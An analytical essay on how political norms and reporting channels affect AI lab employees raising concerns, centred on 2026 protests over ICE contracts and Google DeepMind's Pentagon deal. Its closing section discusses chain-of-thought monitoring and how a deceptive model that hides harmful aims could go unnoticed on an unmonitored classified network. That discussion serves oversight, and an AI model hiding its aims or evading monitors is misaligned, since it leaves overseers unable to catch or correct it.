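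The strongest objection to relying on the labs' categories is that the companies have an interest in where the boundaries fall. A lab loses little business by promising not to help terrorists make bioweapons, but governments are important customers, and a promise to limit surveillance could drive them away. Legislators who copy a lab's list into law may also copy omissions that suit the company. There is no proof that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind left out surveillance for this reason, and the criteria about deaths and measurement adequately explain the omission. But these lists would be of little use to a government that wanted to protect warnings about its own surveillance.

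Legislators could keep precise categories and still protect employees who raise a wider range of concerns. They could protect any employee who reports, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to the public, as New York's general law does, and reserve testing and audits for catastrophic risks. An employee would not need to prove that a danger could kill 50 people before reporting it. The drawback is that there would be more reports to read, and some would be political complaints presented as safety warnings.

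### Telling a category's limits from a norm against politics

At a company with narrow categories but no apolitical norm, staff could argue openly about a surveillance contract at meetings, but the official channel would reject their reports. Google was somewhat like this during the Maven protests, when it had open forums and no AI safety framework. A company could also have broad categories and an apolitical norm. OpenAI's channel accepts concerns about misuse, but an employee who saw surveillance as a political issue might never think to report it there.

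The two barriers should produce different evidence. If a narrow category is the problem, the company will have records of the reports it rejected, and the people who made them will know they were rejected. An apolitical norm may leave few reports to reject, because employees dropped the subject earlier. Narrow categories should also block concerns that aren't political, such as the one about the Tumbler Ridge account, while an apolitical norm should not.

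In practice, a lab's safety framework and its norm against politics can strengthen each other, because a concern that fits no official channel is left to the managers and forums where the norm applies. Over time, staff might also take the framework as a guide to what counts as safety and see everything outside it as opinion.

A company could find out which barrier matters more by widening the range of concerns its reporting channel accepts and changing nothing else. If it announced that staff could report surveillance by customers, and reports arrived within weeks, the old limit on what they could report had probably been holding them back. If none arrived, the company would still have to find out whether staff saw no surveillance, feared retaliation, doubted anyone would act, or thought the subject too political. Microsoft's new reporting channel is close to such a test, but outsiders cannot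 learn the result without published figures.

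## Immigration enforcement in 2026 and the case for staying non-partisan

In January 2026 federal agents killed two US citizens in Minneapolis during the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. An Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot Renee Good early in the month, and Border Patrol agents shot Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, on 24 January. Many AI staff publicly condemned the killings, which had no evident connection with AI. Some also objected to their employers' work for the immigration agencies, a misuse concern that no lab's safety framework covered. A company could discourage staff from arguing about the shootings at work and still let them ask what it sells to ICE. How companies responded in these weeks gives some indication of whether they made that distinction.

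### What AI staff said in public

After Good's death, tech workers began circulating a letter under the name ICEout.tech. They asked chief executives to call the White House and demand that ICE leave American cities, to cancel all company contracts with ICE, and to speak out against its violence. By 26 January more than 450 people had signed, including staff of Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Tech workers urge CEOs to condemn ICE* (2026). The total passed 2,000 in early February. The organisers had some reason to expect results, because they believed tech leaders had persuaded President Trump to call off a similar operation in San Francisco in October.

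Only about 270 of the first 450 signatories gave their names (TechRepublic, *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs*, 2026). Anne Diemer, who organised the letter, said of the others, "They don't want to be in the next round of layoffs". Their anonymity is better evidence of fear of retaliation than of an apolitical norm, since people who thought politics had no place at work would probably not have signed.

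Several senior researchers spoke under their own names. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, called Pretti's killing "absolutely shameful" and wrote that everyone should denounce it "regardless of political affiliation". Transformer's *AI workers are speaking out about the Minnesota killing* collected similar posts by other staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Kath Korevec, a product director at Google Labs, began one sentence with "No matter what side you're on". These phrases, like Alex Turner's assurance that his concern was "not about politics", suggest that the speakers expected some people to take their comments as a partisan attack.

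Sounding neutral was hard. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, called events in Minnesota "pretty beyond the pale" and urged state and federal officials to find a way to de-escalate. He later had to explain that he was not accusing state officials of wrongdoing or blaming both sides.

The chief executives of the main AI companies said nothing in public that weekend. On Monday 26 January Sam Altman wrote to all OpenAI staff that "What's happening with ICE is going too far". According to Bloomberg Law's *Altman, Amodei Join Tech Workers Decrying Minnesota Violence* (2026), he distinguished between deporting violent criminals and what ICE was doing. The Blaze quoted passages in which he also called Trump "a very strong leader" and promised that OpenAI would speak up "as needed".

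Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of "the horror we're seeing in Minnesota". People of Color in Tech (2026) reported that he also told NBC News that Anthropic had "no current contracts with ICE", and commended Trump for considering an independent investigation. Semafor's *Silicon Valley divided over response to Minneapolis shootings* (2026) interpreted both executives' praise as an attempt to avoid angering the White House. If so, they had a fear similar to the one that kept some of their staff anonymous.

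In his remark about contracts, Amodei told staff something about their own company's business, which criticism of ICE alone did not do. But a lab without an ICE contract may still have a partner that has one. WIRED's *Google DeepMind Staffers Ask Leaders to Keep Them ‘Physically Safe’ From ICE* cites a New York Times report that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had discussed pressing their leaders to cut ties with Palantir, a data company that works for ICE.

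### The petition and the forum at Google

On 6 February more than 900 Google employees published a petition asking the company to end its work for ICE and for Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that includes the Border Patrol. They also asked Google to disclose its ties to the agencies, limit the use of its products for state violence, answer questions at a live meeting, and protect its own workers from immigration agents. About 30 per cent of the signers worked in Google Cloud, the division that sells services to the agencies, according to ThePrint's *More than 900 employees call on Google to end ICE, CBP contracts* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

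Two of the employees told the BBC that they had written an open letter because Sundar Pichai and other leaders had failed to address the extent of the federal work (Hays, *Google staff call for firm to cut ties with ICE*). Google declined to comment.

The Department of Homeland Security had already publicly listed Google among the companies whose AI it used to improve "operational efficiency", and Turner found that Google sold cloud services to ICE through other firms. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Google answered that immigration agents were using commercially available services. In October 2025, Google had also removed apps for reporting ICE sightings from its app store, while hosting an app made by CBP. App developers told 404 Media that Google had chosen a side. Whether or not the developers were right, both decisions were Google's own, so its 2019 guidelines clearly allowed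 staff to question them.

The petition passed 1,200 signatures the following week. Google had more than 100,000 workers in 2019, so the signatories were probably about 1 per cent of staff or less, compared with about 6 per cent for the 2018 letter against Project Maven. A stronger norm against politics could explain part of the drop, but so could the 2024 firings or the weaker job market, which Bloomberg blamed for the more muted tone of employee activism. The petition was also only a week old.

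*Google is censoring anti-ICE speech in the workplace as 1,200 employees call*, published in the newsletter Blood in the Machine, reported that, according to employees, Google had removed posts from its Memegen forum and warned people who posted about ICE. Google's leaders had not acknowledged the petition or answered questions about the contracts. Google does not appear to have replied publicly to the claims about Memegen.

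One of the organisers, an engineer who gave his name as Alex, told BITM that almost everyone he had spoken to wanted Google to drop ICE, and that opposition among ordinary employees was "very rare". He could easily have overestimated the agreement, because colleagues who support ICE have little reason to say so to someone running a petition against it, and a norm against politics at work may keep them quiet as well as ICE's critics.

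DeepMind staff also worried about their own safety. Two days after Pretti's death, one of them asked on an internal board what the company was doing to keep employees "physically safe from ICE" at the office and on the way to work. More than 20 colleagues endorsed the question. No senior leader had answered by that evening, though only a few hours had passed.

Google's head of security did answer another employee, who had heard that a federal agent had tried to enter the company's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The agent had arrived unannounced the previous autumn, and staff had refused entry because the agent had no warrant. The head of security was therefore willing to discuss immigration enforcement in writing when the question was factual and about the building.

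### Being told to focus on the mission

The Verge's *‘Shut up and focus on the mission’* (2026) describes interviews with workers at companies including Google, YouTube and Microsoft. Most said they had been told, openly or by implication, to keep to the company's mission, and feared for their jobs if they didn't. The headline quotes a YouTube employee's summary of how companies had treated their workers, not a reported order. The employee also said leaders did not want staff "bringing in the outside world" and preferred a "narrow definition of the job".

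That is close to a definition of an apolitical norm, which the employee had apparently inferred from what leaders talked about and what they left out. Another Google employee, however, said that in some of her meetings people had acknowledged the events, and that Dean's public statement had heartened her. She thought colleagues on work visas would feel especially vulnerable about speaking. Norms seem to have varied between teams at Google, as the research on shared beliefs about voice would predict.

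Microsoft had a channel for political discussion on its internal forum, and The Verge saw posts there about the protests and the people ICE had killed. But one Microsoft employee said that in her part of the company "it feels like there's no space to talk about it". Another, who worked on the Azure cloud service, compared the dissent she had seen to "a whisper", although she and many colleagues discussed ICE openly in person. Employees who can discuss politics in a separate channel may still doubt that they can raise a related concern in a team meeting.

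These interviews show how some unhappy employees saw their companies, but not how many colleagues agreed. People who were content to keep politics out of work had less reason to contact a reporter. The interviewees also mixed an apolitical norm with fear, often describing both in the same sentence.

### A norm that staff set for themselves

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research into how models work internally, wrote that he could generally serve the world best as a "non-partisan expert". He described his views as quite moderate and said that "the bar is very high for me to comment", but Pretti's death had met it.

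Olah described a limit he had set for himself and did not mention any company rule. Several other tech leaders said that they too normally avoided politics in public. An employer could lift all its restrictions on political talk without changing how such people behave. The norm is common among AI researchers, and Transformer predicted that many of them would rather get on with their research than enter "the mind-killing field that is politics".

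Olah's version sets a high threshold for public comment instead of banning a subject. A shocking event that everyone can see on video would meet it. The threshold would be a poor guide for our engineer, who has read a contract clause and suspects that a customer will use the model for surveillance. Nothing has happened yet, and by the time the evidence shocks anyone's conscience, the company may have been supplying the customer for years. But someone who holds back on social media can still question a contract at work.

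Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the biggest donor to a pro-Trump political fund in the second half of 2025. Aidan Clark, a researcher at the company, disagreed with some of Brockman's politics but thought that a person's politics "shouldn't immediately transfer to their work", even if that person was a leader. Clark added that he would leave if he came to believe that his own work at OpenAI was making the world worse.

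### The case for staying non-partisan

People who want AI safety to stay non-partisan usually accept that it involves some politics, since asking a government to require tests of dangerous models is itself political. They advise taking the positions that safety requires and keeping quiet about everything else, because each further position has a downside.

One risk of taking sides on immigration enforcement is losing votes for AI safety laws. In early 2026 Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than either party had. A federal law on AI testing would therefore need support from both parties. If Republicans came to see safety researchers as opponents of Trump's immigration policy, they might vote against bioweapons testing requirements they would otherwise have accepted. Even if such a law passed, a party that saw it as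 its opponents' project would have more reason to repeal it after winning an election.

Supporters of staying non-partisan often cite climate change. Campaigners appealed to everyone's interest in a habitable planet, but Americans now divide on it largely by party. Companies that stood to lose from regulation had good reason to present climate policy as a left-wing cause, and campaigners made that easier by taking sides on unrelated issues. AI companies could present safety rules the same way. The comparison is weaker as evidence for keeping quiet, because industry opposition might have split the parties no matter how carefully campaigners spoke.

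Trust matters more for AI than for many other subjects because few politicians can check the research themselves. If a scientist like Olah told a Senate committee that a model had learned to hide its aims, the senators would have to decide whether to believe him without being able to evaluate the evidence. They would have an easy reason to dismiss the warning if he had spent the year attacking their party.

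Adding a second cause can also shrink a coalition. Suppose 70 of 100 colleagues would sign a letter asking for stricter bioweapons tests, and 50 would sign one against ICE contracts. A single letter with both demands could get at most 50 signatures, and only 20 if the two groups overlapped as little as possible (70 plus 50, minus 100). The ICEout.tech letter had this problem on a smaller scale. An engineer who wanted to cancel a contract, but did not think a chief executive should tell the president where to send federal agents, could not sign for only the first demand.

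Armstrong's business case for Coinbase's ban was based on productivity and harmony. The argument here is about whether safety warnings will persuade anyone, so a person who enjoys political debate and dislikes employers' restrictions could still accept it.

### Replies

Critics reply that people also see silence as taking a position. James Dyett, who works on OpenAI's global business team, wrote that tech leaders had shown "far more outrage" over a wealth tax than over ICE. The YouTube employee wanted to know which side the company was on. Someone who speaks up about taxes but calls immigration too political has not stayed neutral, and it is fair for colleagues to notice that.

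This reply is more damaging to executives than to researchers. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic had donated to Trump's inauguration, as had Altman, and the heads of Apple, Amazon and AMD attended a film screening at the White House on the evening Pretti died. A researcher who comments on no political subject is much less open to the charge. But if a company's leaders are politically active while its researchers stay out of politics, the public may assume that everyone there shares the leaders' views.

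Turner appealed to researchers' self-interest, saying in a remark quoted by Transformer that they will find it hard to do good work in a country where masked men execute civilians in the street. Lisa Conn, another organiser of the ICEout.tech letter, similarly argued that killings by the government are "really bad for business". Both were trying to reach people who would not respond to a moral or partisan argument. Like the business students in Sonenshein's experiment, they may have gained listeners by shifting the discussion to practical concerns.

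Silence can also reduce trust. AI companies ask the public to believe that their staff will warn of dangerous uses of the technology. People who fear immigration raids may doubt this if they see staff say nothing when the agency conducting the raids is a customer. Nobody seems to have measured whether safety experts lose more credibility by speaking about such events or by ignoring them, and the answer probably differs between audiences.

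The most serious difficulty with the advice to avoid unrelated subjects is that people disagree about which subjects belong to AI safety. Someone who mainly fears that models will escape control may see immigration enforcement as a separate cause, while someone who fears that a small group will use AI to take lasting power may see a government's ability to track its opponents as a safety concern. The advice cannot settle this disagreement, because people must decide which subjects are unrelated before they can follow it.

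Criticism of one administration also does not have to be partisan. A person who would object to the same surveillance under a president of the other party is applying a standard, even if only one party can break it at the time. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a critic would object in both cases, so a company or researcher will be more convincing if they write the standard down before a dispute than if they announce it during one.

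The argument for non-partisanship is persuasive for public statements on general politics. It is much weaker for questions asked inside a company, because senators and voters normally don't hear them. Leaks narrow this difference. The New York Times, for example, had Altman's internal message within about a day. But an engineer who asks whether ICE uses a particular product, and under what terms, risks little of the movement's credibility even if the question leaks.

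### Whether the norm reached concerns about products

The table sorts the main episodes by how closely they concerned the employer.

| What staff raised | Subject | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts condemning Pretti's killing | Government conduct | No reported discipline |
| Google petition on ICE and CBP contracts | The company's products | No acknowledgement by the following week, according to BITM |
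| DeepMind question about protection from ICE | Staff safety | No senior reply by that evening |
| Report of an agent at Google's Cambridge office | Staff safety | An explanation from the head of security |
| Posts about ICE on Memegen | Products, general politics or both | Removals and warnings, according to employees |

WIRED reported that Google's top executives stayed silent about the shooting, even inside the company. They also had not answered the petition a week later. They could have avoided general politics and still answered it, because Google's guidelines make an exception for company business, but that exception made no visible difference to whether staff got an answer. This doesn't prove that the norm kept executives from answering. They may have promised customers confidentiality or feared government retaliation, and they have ignored petitions on many subjects.

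Senior staff seem to have been able to call a federal agency's conduct shameful on social media, while less senior staff who asked inside the company about contracts got no reply. But Dean was writing outside work and would have been very hard to replace, so his experience is weak evidence of what would have happened to a junior engineer who posted the same words on Memegen.

Whether Google followed its own rules depends on which posts moderators removed from Memegen. The employees accused Google of stifling criticism of its ICE contracts, but BITM said more broadly that warnings went to people who posted "ICE-related content". If moderators deleted a meme about Google Cloud's work for ICE, they suppressed the kind of criticism that the 2019 guidelines permit. A meme about the shooting alone would be general political speech, though Google's 2024 ban on "geopolitical content" does not obviously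 cover a police operation in an American city. According to Business Standard, Google said in 2019 that deleting threads was a last resort.

Google could settle the question by publishing the removed posts, or at least a count by subject. Posts that didn't mention the killings but asked what ICE buys from Google would be the most revealing. If moderators left those up, the norm probably covered only general politics. Staff could raise product concerns in at least one place: later that February, Turner posted objections to a possible military contract in a DeepMind discussion channel and won wide support.

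Staff at other companies also raised concerns about customers. More than 1,400 Salesforce employees circulated a letter asking their chief executive to rule out business with ICE, according to Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026). Even at Palantir, one of the agency's main suppliers, an employee wrote in the company chat, "In my opinion ICE are the bad guys".

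An employee of CLEAR, which verifies travellers' identities from their biometric data, told The Verge that staff felt pressure to "fall in line" and not question much. The employee worried that the government could use the data for immigration checks. When The Verge asked, CLEAR's chief privacy officer replied, "We do not work with ICE and never have, full stop." This statement addresses much of the employee's worry without taking a position on immigration, though it does not rule out future work with ICE or sharing data with another agency. The company could have told its staff the same thing.

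## Military contracts in 2026 and Alex Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind

Alex Turner began his campaign at Google DeepMind over immigration enforcement. Within a month he was also trying to stop Google from selling AI to the Pentagon without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He repeatedly raised his concerns with colleagues and executives, but Google signed the contract anyway. His case therefore helps show what obstacles employees face after they decide to raise such a concern.

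### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the language, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

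In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner gives two reasons why the word "lawful" offers little protection. First, the Pentagon had insisted that attacks such as second strikes on shipwrecked survivors were legal, though independent experts called them potential war crimes. Second, legislators wrote surveillance law without AI in mind. Turner distinguishes surveillance, which collects data, from profiling, which draws conclusions from it, such as whether a person dislikes the government. An agency that lawfully holds data on millions of people could use a model to profile all of them.

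The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and a commander may not want to learn during an operation that a company objects. But these reasons support having Congress set the limits more than they support having no limits, and Congress had not set any.

Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, and to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Turner says the government normally reserves for compromised foreign firms. On 3 March Hegseth designated it one. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Hegseth had at first claimed that military contractors must stop using Claude even in work unrelated to the Pentagon, but he backed down on that point.

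Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review. CCIA, a technology trade association, called the decision troubling in its commentary *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned that it left contractors uncertain about what could get them excluded.

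Anthropic treated these uses as red lines, so its staff's willingness to object to them is weak evidence about whether the company has a norm against politics. A better test would be whether employees were willing to argue that the company should accept the Pentagon's terms, or that it should protect foreigners as well as Americans from surveillance.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said the contract protected the same red lines, but according to Turner, some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. An OpenAI employee with doubts could therefore ask whether the contract did what the company said. That question is easier to raise at work than whether OpenAI should serve the military, because the employee only has to hold the company to its own statement.

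### How Google's promises changed

According to Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, the agreement under which Google bought the company in 2014 barred military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018 Google adopted AI principles that listed "Applications we will not pursue", including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The same year DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

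On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-authored a post announcing new principles, which dropped the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. He later told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous, and that companies needed to work with governments because nobody could assume democratic values would win. He also said, "Nothing's changed about our principles", explaining that Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its risk of harm.

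Turner replied that Hassabis could not both remove the prohibitions and claim that nothing had changed. Hassabis may have meant that the company still applied the underlying test of whether a contract's harms outweigh its benefits, but it is harder for employees to show that a contract fails this test than that it breaks a prohibition. An engineer can show that a contract breaks a prohibition just by comparing the two texts. Weighing harms against benefits requires knowing what the customer will do, and under "all lawful use" terms the customer may never tell the company.

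Hassabis distrusted fixed rules because, he told his biographer, people who write them years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He also said that even a governance board might fail "when it came to the crunch". He preferred to earn Google's trust and take part in the decision when a safety issue arose. Turner objected that a person in that position faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency, and owns shares in the company.

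### An email, a post and a petition

Turner considered a petition over immigration enforcement but guessed that Google would hardly notice if 100 research engineers quit, though it might notice the loss of one or two people it couldn't replace. He decided to approach Dean, who had publicly condemned the killing of Alex Pretti, and wrote to him on 9 February. Dean suggested that Turner email Hassabis, Sundar Pichai and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud.

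In that email, Turner said he had "no problem with Google working with lawful administrations of either US political party", then wrote, "My concern is not about politics". None of the three replied, and the disclaimer might not have persuaded them. A reader on the forum LessWrong who praised Turner's essay still called Google's support for ICE "severely politicized" and doubted that the evidence would convince a Republican. The reader did not say the same about the Pentagon contract. This is only one comment, but it suggests that a concern about ICE can sound more partisan than one about the military, even though the federal government is the customer in both cases.

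On 26 February Turner posted in DeepMind's current events channel about reports that Google was close to a deal. He made little effort to sound neutral, writing that the Pentagon had claimed it was legal to kill more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela, "most of whom were likely innocent fishermen", and urging the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He reports no deletion, warning or punishment, and he kept posting.

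Turner chose to post his arguments in the channel partly because senior people read it, and he felt it would be presumptuous for a research scientist to tell them directly what to consider. He also wanted colleagues to know that others shared their discomfort. Some later posts let people hint, in a way they could deny, that they would leave over a deal, which suggests that saying so openly felt risky.

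*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer in London who resigned in October, wrote to her team about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, and asked to discuss it at a team meeting. A senior manager refused. Liguori then shared news articles about the contract in internal channels. She said Google deleted the ones containing the word "genocide" for breaking a policy against "aggressive language".

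Turner had accused a government of killing innocent people, and his post stayed up, so someone who studied only his case would conclude that DeepMind staff could say what they liked about military customers. The two cases differ in country, team, channel and conflict, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered. But if Liguori is right about the deletions, moderators were applying a rule about tone to words that journalists had chosen, much as Microsoft's email filter selected messages by the words they contained.

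Turner also wrote a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance. About 250 people from DeepMind and Google Research signed it within a day or two. The petition was supposed to stay internal, but The New York Times obtained it. According to a footnote, many signatories opposed "warrantless surveillance of any citizens of the world", but had left foreigners out of the demand "to increase the probability of achieving our request". Turner came to regret that they had narrowed their demand to fit Anthropic's position, because they had given up something they wanted before negotiations began or anyone at Google objected.

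### Support from outside Google

On 9 March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Turner had introduced him to it, and says he was responsible for 8 of the 18 signatures from DeepMind. The New York Times reported on 18 March that the brief had added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on Google, which had already dropped Project Maven after staff protests. Staff had therefore made the deal harder to reach, at least for a while, by speaking publicly. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief. He argued that if the threat against Anthropic stood, the government could make the same threat against Google in every later negotiation. Microsoft filed a brief, but Google did not.

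Turner had less success with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit whose conference he was attending in Paris when Hegseth issued the ultimatum. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, told the closing session that the association was likely to poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. Nearly everyone in the hall raised a hand in favour, but the association never held the poll. Turner says its interim director gave him several reasons over the following days, including lack of time, uncertainty about which principle to cite, and Anthropic's own statement.

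No employer had told these researchers to keep politics out of work. If Turner's account is accurate, people who speak freely about a danger in general may hesitate when it would mean criticising a particular government. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason, but the stated reasons were procedural. An organisation founded in 2024 may not have had a way to take a position in two days, though that excuse is less convincing for the two months before Google signed.

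### The 25-page proposal

Turner used vacation days to write a proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon instead of "all lawful use". He suggested two limits:

- Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack. Systems that shoot down incoming munitions would be exempt.
- Google's AI would not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already identified subjects of an investigation. This would protect people of every nationality, with stronger protection for those in the United States.

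A review body of seven senior staff, two of them from Google Cloud, would advise on contracts. It could delay a deal by ten days at most. Leaders could override it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose any overrides. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memoranda showing why the customer's intended uses were lawful, and decline any uses that failed Google's standards.

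Experts in military and surveillance law commented on the draft, and one called it "actually pretty good". Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused it. But the second limit answers a common objection to including surveillance in safety rules, that nobody can define or measure it. An auditor with access could check whether a system was producing files on people who weren't under investigation.

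Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They read his message but did not answer. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited about the proposal but said he would hear nothing for months. The Pentagon had given AI contractors until 8 July to accept its terms, so Turner asked the senior staff to decide whether Hassabis should see the proposal again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not reply. Turner never received an evaluation, though in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* he calls the junior staff's work "an initial review".

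Throughout March, senior managers had assured Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. The managers may have believed this, but Turner did not. He circulated a memo giving his reasons, including that Google had given a student protester's account data to ICE without the notice it promised users. The memo did not seem to change anyone's mind.

### The deal and the resignations

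In April more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI contracts, about half the number who had signed February's petition against work for the immigration agencies. Turner signed the letter, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit to set. Others who found some classified work acceptable may have been less willing to sign.

Late that month, newspapers reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Turner learned of the agreement from a Signal group chat and says Google never announced it internally. According to the press reports he quotes, the contract includes a statement that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful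 government decisions, and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Turner considers the statement non-binding and weaker than OpenAI's terms.

On 11 February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg News showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. A concern about weapons could therefore get through the last stage at Google when a reviewer had a specific project to examine. Turner points out that an "all lawful use" contract removes that opportunity, because the customer doesn't have to bring each new use to Google.

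Staff who heard only the official reason, that Google lacked resources, would not have known that an ethical objection had succeeded. Those who already thought such objections were futile would have had no reason to change their minds.

Turner left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security at Google, also resigned over the Pentagon contract. *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"* (Collins, 2026) reports that he called the decision "unavoidable". When Turner published his essay in July, he knew of nobody else who had left because of the deal. Biddle reports that Liguori had stopped working the day after news of the deal broke, using sick leave and holiday; Liguori formally resigned in October. Dean left in August to found a company, and no public evidence connects his departure with the contract.

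### How much of the account others confirm

Google does not appear to have replied publicly to Turner's essay. The essay quotes the usual defence from Google's managers, that giving the military access to the company's commercial models on industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". That defence does not address how Google handled Turner's proposal.

The table separates the four stages at which a concern can be lost and shows where Turner's account has outside support.

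| Stage | What Turner says happened | Support from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the concern as a work matter | He researched Google's government contracts and treated them as company business | The government's own list names Google as an AI supplier |
| Deciding to raise it | He emailed executives, posted to colleagues and organised a petition | The New York Times reported the petition |
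| Finding a channel | His posts stayed up, but he had to message the chief executive to get his proposal considered | None known |
| Getting an answer | Three executives ignored his email, and senior policy staff never sent an evaluation | The contract, as reported, contains none of his proposed limits |

The account of the private exchanges with Dean, Hassabis and the policy staff relies on Turner's word. He declined to quote private messages without permission and told readers to weigh his descriptions accordingly. He had also resigned in protest, which gave him reason to see neglect where a manager might say people were busy. He acknowledges that there may have been a review nobody told him about.

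### Whether the case counts against the norm

Turner's experience is evidence against a simple version of the claim that norms against politics silence AI staff. He criticised the government by name on a company forum for weeks, and by his account nobody punished him. He also collected 250 signatures in two days, which would have been hard if most of his colleagues had believed that military contracts were too political for work.

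But Turner is a poor guide to how an average employee would behave. He could afford to be unemployed, and OpenAI's safety team contacted him about working there. Pretti's death had angered him so much that he kept a recurring reminder on his phone with Pretti's picture. Even so, he was sometimes frightened, organised through private messages and avoided the press. His account does not include colleagues who agreed with him but did nothing, or those who thought he was wrong but kept quiet.

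The unwritten rule Turner describes most clearly was about rank. He pictured a "responsible" research scientist as someone who might send a worried message to a manager but would never write to Google's top executives uninvited. Detert and Edmondson found that employees at an ordinary corporation held similar beliefs about going over a boss's head. An employee who held this belief might stay silent about a dangerous test result as well as about a contract, so the belief would not favour either kind of concern.

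A norm against politics could explain why Turner's concern failed at the last stage, but not very well. The policy staff received contract clauses and a plan for a committee, with no demand that Google denounce anyone. They may have been too busy, or known that Google Cloud and Pichai would decide the matter. They could also see what had happened to Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, speculated in 2025 that the company had dropped its limits on military AI because it feared ill-treatment by the administration. If he was right, politics mattered because executives worried about how the government would react, rather than about arguments between colleagues.

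Turner's proposal could be compared with a long, unsolicited proposal about bioweapons safeguards, sent to the same policy staff in the same month. A prompt answer to that one would suggest that the subject of Turner's proposal was the problem, while another delay of months would suggest that the problem was how DeepMind handles ideas from research scientists. Nobody outside the company can make this comparison.

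The case therefore refines the claim more than it refutes it. A company can let staff discuss a contract freely and still give them no way to affect it. Lifting a norm against politics at such a company would produce more posts and signatures but might not change the contract. Over time it might not even produce more posts, because colleagues who watched Turner fail have learned that a careful proposal can go unanswered. If they keep quiet next time, it will be because they think speaking up is futile, though an outsider could easily mistake their silence for reluctance to talk politics.

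### When military use is also a control problem

Turner argues that the Pentagon contract also increases the risk that people lose control of an AI system. A safety case is a developer's argument that a model will not cause catastrophic harm. Turner thinks any credible safety case for Google's models would rely heavily on monitoring their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A model that had acquired harmful aims would probably hide them in its answers, but its reasoning might reveal them. Google DeepMind's safety framework discusses this kind of monitoring.

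Someone has to read a model's reasoning, or run software that does. Turner thinks that on a classified military network, cut off from Google's computers, no trained person would do so by default. A deceptive model would then be less likely to get caught, and might also have access to military infrastructure and senior decision-makers. He does not want Google's engineers to read military secrets, and hopes the military will develop its own monitoring with help from the US government's AI testing centre.

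The argument depends on some guesses. Turner does not know how the system is set up, but he infers that Google installs its model on the military's own servers because he doubts that a commander would send mission details to Google. The Pentagon may already monitor the model, and the risk arises only if a model has harmful aims. The question is still reasonable, and Google could answer it without revealing secrets by stating whether anyone checks the model's reasoning.

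Military contracts can raise both misuse and catastrophic-risk concerns. An engineer could object to the same contract because the government might use the model to profile its critics, or because nobody would notice if the model deceived its users. The company's safety framework covers the second objection but not the first. If staff raised both and the company answered only the second, that would be good evidence that how a concern is classified affects how the company treats it, since the customer, the contract and the likely consequences of refusing would be the same.

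Turner put the argument in an appendix to his essay, under the question of whether any of this affects existential risk from AI. An engineer who led with it inside a lab might be taken more seriously, but the Pentagon could then resolve the control problem by hiring trained monitors and still profile dissidents under careful supervision.

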